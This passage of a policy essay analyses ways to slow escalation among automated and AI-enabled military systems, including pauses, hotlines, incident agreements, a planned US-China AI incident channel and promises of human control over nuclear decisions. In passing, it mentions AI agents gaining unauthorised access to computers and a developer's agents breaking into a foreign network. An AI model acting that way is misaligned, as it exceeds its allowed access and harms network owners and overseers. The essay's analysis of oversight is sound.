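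A study of 500 large companies on the Tokyo exchange from 2014 to 2021 found that trading pauses reduced later volatility. The exchange keeps accepting orders during a pause, and traders sent in orders that pushed prices back. The median pause at the morning opening lasted three minutes. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling, the situation most like a crisis.

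Results from other markets are mixed. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found that volatility fell after pauses on European exchanges, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders work out a price during the pause but caused extra volatility afterwards. The Nasdaq study compared trading before and after pauses were introduced, so other changes in the market may explain part of the difference from Tokyo.

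### What a military pause would need

In a military version, both sides' automated systems would hold fire for, say, 15 minutes once fighting reached a set level. Commanders could use that time to find out what had started the exchange.

For a pause to work, both sides would have to stop at almost the same moment, which is difficult even for institutions that trust each other. In March 2020 the Chicago futures exchange was not connected to the automatic halt signal. Its staff heard each halt announced on an open conference call with the stock exchanges and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Two automated weapon systems that responded to each other every second could exchange 60 attacks in a minute.

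Both sides must also be able to see the trigger, and a war has no public measure like a share index. A count of missile launches might work, since both sides can track launches by radar, although their counts could differ.

Neither side should gain by breaking the pause. Suppose the pause is worth P to each side, and that a side that secretly keeps moving gains b a minute until its opponent notices after D minutes. If the opponent then ends the pause, cheating pays only when:

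b × D > P

With P = 20, a side that gains 2 a minute by bringing up missile launchers has no reason to cheat if its opponent would notice within ten minutes. Ships move more slowly. If a side gains only 0.1 a minute by moving them, its opponent has 200 minutes to notice. Hackers who gain 0.001 a minute inside an opponent's network come out ahead if they stay hidden for more than two weeks. A pause is therefore easier to keep for missile launches and ship movements than for cyber operations.

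The magnet effect has a military equivalent. A commander who expects a pause after the twentieth missile may hurry to fire before the pause starts. A pause also leaves each side holding any territory it has just taken, which suits an invader who has finished advancing. The defender would probably insist that troops return to their earlier positions, which takes much longer to arrange than a ceasefire.

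The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours shows how a broken pause can make a crisis worse. On 22 October the UN Security Council called for a ceasefire within 12 hours. Fighting soon resumed, each side blamed the other, and Israeli forces completed their encirclement of an Egyptian army. The Soviet Union then threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces, including nuclear ones, on higher alert.

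### Hotlines and rules for encounters

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and deliver. Soviet leaders broadcast their final reply on public radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, known as the hotline. It carried typed text, which gave each side time to translate a message accurately and think about the answer.

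The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why, so that they would not mistake the flight for American intervention in the war. Nobody can say how Moscow would have reacted without the message, but that kind of misunderstanding can cause inadvertent escalation.

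A hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse to talk to show anger, or because its officials have not yet agreed on what to say. When hotlines do succeed, the leaders may matter more than the equipment, since leaders who use one already want to avoid a war.

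The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned American and Soviet warships and aircraft from simulating attacks on each other, set out signals for manoeuvres and required the two sides to meet every year to discuss incidents. A crew that knew the rules could recognise a routine movement without consulting its government.

Horowitz thinks the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly", and cites a 1985 article by Sean Lynn-Jones that calls it "a quiet success for arms control". Its effect is hard to measure because relations between the two countries were already improving when they signed it. It also could not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters.

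Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. States would share information about military systems that use machine learning, particularly when deploying them, and notify each other of accidents. He expects it to work best in peacetime. Outsiders cannot see how autonomous a drone is, and a state may hesitate to describe a system if doing so would help an opponent copy or defeat it.

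Software also makes it hard to convince an opponent that an attack was accidental. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack on its ship was an accident. It expects the other state to claim an accident 90% of the time if the attack was accidental and 60% of the time if it was deliberate. Hearing the claim raises its estimate only to 27%. If the other state also sends technical records that just 10% of deliberate attackers could fake, the estimate rises to 69%. An agreement would therefore help more if it specified in advance which records to exchange.

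### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they also established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and left open which incidents would justify using it and what information the two sides would share.

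The United States and China had not finished their direct warning channel by mid-November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development.

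Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on which incidents would trigger a notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects notifications when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials may stop treating them as urgent if they arrive every week. Chan's would reserve the channel for serious cases, but the first warning might arrive after the harm had occurred.

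Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule, a fast channel saves little time. Suppose a developer needs eight days to notice that its agents have broken into a foreign network, as OpenAI did in July, then one day to trace the cause and two to tell its government. If that government takes another day to tell the other government, the total is 12 days. Cutting that last step to an hour would shorten the total to just over 11 days.

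Who answers also matters. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could compare server records when diplomats could not. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Technical staff would therefore need the authority to alert senior officials and a rule for when to do so. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

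The channel has no track record yet. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason for hope, because two American companies cooperated once they compared evidence, but they were not military rivals.

### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted joint principles to the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement was an important step because it included China, but it was narrower than the 2022 principles because it didn't cover the information behind the decision.

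The US Congress adopted a similar principle in a December 2024 defence act, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by banning federal spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

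Horowitz's list of states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions does not include Russia. Russia also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which both Russia and the United States opposed. Such resolutions are not binding, but according to Horowitz, an international commission on military AI has proposed binding limits.

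A leader can keep a promise that a human will make the launch decision and still depend on software for everything that leads up to it, such as detecting the attack, estimating its size, predicting the enemy's next move and recommending a target. The 2022 wording covers more because it mentions "informing" decisions, but it doesn't specify which actions count as "critical".

AI is already moving into these earlier steps. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large amounts of data. The paper warns that speed may weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. Plans matter because in an emergency a president chooses among options prepared earlier.

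Agahi describes a Pentagon project to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Combining the data could help, but it could also weaken the check that separate sensors provide. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false warning once in 1,000 cases, independently of each other. Both will be wrong about once in a million cases. If shared software adds a joint error in one case in 100,000, joint errors become about 11 times as common. The president would still decide, but could be relying on two warnings caused by the same software error.

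A promise to keep humans in control is as hard to verify as a threat to respond automatically. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot use satellites to check whether a computer waits for a person's approval. They could exchange descriptions of their procedures or invite observers to exercises. These measures would show how the system works in normal conditions, but not how a frightened government would use it in a crisis.

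Horowitz also points out that states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike may be the least willing to promise human control, because an automatic response is most valuable to them. Such promises are therefore easiest to obtain from the states whose behavior they would change least. The promises can still influence what a military buys and give officers grounds to object to a dangerous design.

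Horowitz suggests that states might also share safety technology, as a modern version of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. He concedes that how this would work for AI is unclear. Software that makes a warning system more reliable also makes it more useful in a war, unlike a lock, which makes a weapon safer without making it more effective.

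### Nuclear postures that leave more time

A state can give up launch on warning without anyone else's agreement. A false alarm then won't cause a launch, even if every check fails. This benefit comes from preventing the state's own mistakes, so it doesn't depend on whether the opponent believes the state has given up the option.

The drawback is that a real attack may destroy weapons that the state could have launched. A state with 400 missiles in silos and 160 on submarines at sea might lose all 400 and still be able to retaliate with 160, but one with only the silos might lose every missile. The state would also need a reliable way to pass authority to a successor if the leader died in the attack.

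Leaders can wait more easily when their forces are more likely to survive an attack, but building submarines and mobile launchers takes many years. Rivals may respond by building more weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026. Sending mobile launchers out of their bases in a crisis protects them but can look like preparation for an attack.

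Some measures that add time are hard to verify. In Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken launches, keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coast lowered the risk considerably. But a navy could prove it was doing this only by revealing where its submarines were, which would make them easier to destroy.

Removing warheads from missiles is easier to inspect and would add hours or days to the time needed to launch. It could also create a race in a crisis. If both sides needed a day to put the warheads back, the first to finish would have a temporary advantage, and each would watch the other for signs of starting. The danger is smaller if both keep some submarines armed at sea, because the side that finished first still couldn't destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

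Limits on conventional automated systems work much faster. A navy could let a ship intercept incoming missiles without restriction but require a person's approval to fire more than five missiles at an attacker. In the earlier example of two warships with 90 missiles each, this limit on both ships would stop the exchange after ten missiles instead of 180. If only one ship had the limit, the other could keep firing, but the first could still defend itself while its captain decided what to do.

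Such limits fail if an opponent learns and plans around them, or if the system cannot reach the person whose approval it needs. Commanders can also raise them under pressure. Nobody has published evidence from combat on how well the limits work, so the case for them rests on the reasoning behind the feedback model.

### When one-sided delay invites attack

Military planners object that delay is dangerous if only one side accepts it, because the other side can keep moving. The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some measures than to others.

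| Measure | What happens if the opponent ignores it | Does the objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | The opponent attacks forces that are holding fire | Yes, unless each side quickly detects cheating and can resume at once |
| Hotline or incident channel | The opponent ignores or misuses messages | No, if forces can defend themselves while officials talk |
| Rules for encounters | Its ships behave aggressively | Mostly not, because crews keep the right to self-defence |
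| Promise of human control | It might strike before a leader can decide | Only for states without survivable forces or a working succession |
| Giving up launch on warning | It might destroy missiles in their silos | Only for states that depend on those missiles |
| More survivable forces | It gains less from striking first | No |
| Limits on automated attack, with free interception | It can attack faster for a short time | Partly, if the defender has to destroy launchers to survive |

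The objection is most convincing in a fast conventional battle, where a few minutes can decide who keeps a ship or a bridge. It is much weaker for a state with nuclear submarines at sea, because an attacker cannot remove the threat of retaliation by striking first.

Communication becomes dangerous if one side stops defending itself while it waits for an answer. An attacker could claim that its software malfunctioned and ask for an hour to investigate while its troops keep advancing. The defender can limit this risk by asking for something it can observe immediately, such as ships turning back or drones landing, and by keeping its own defences active until that happens.
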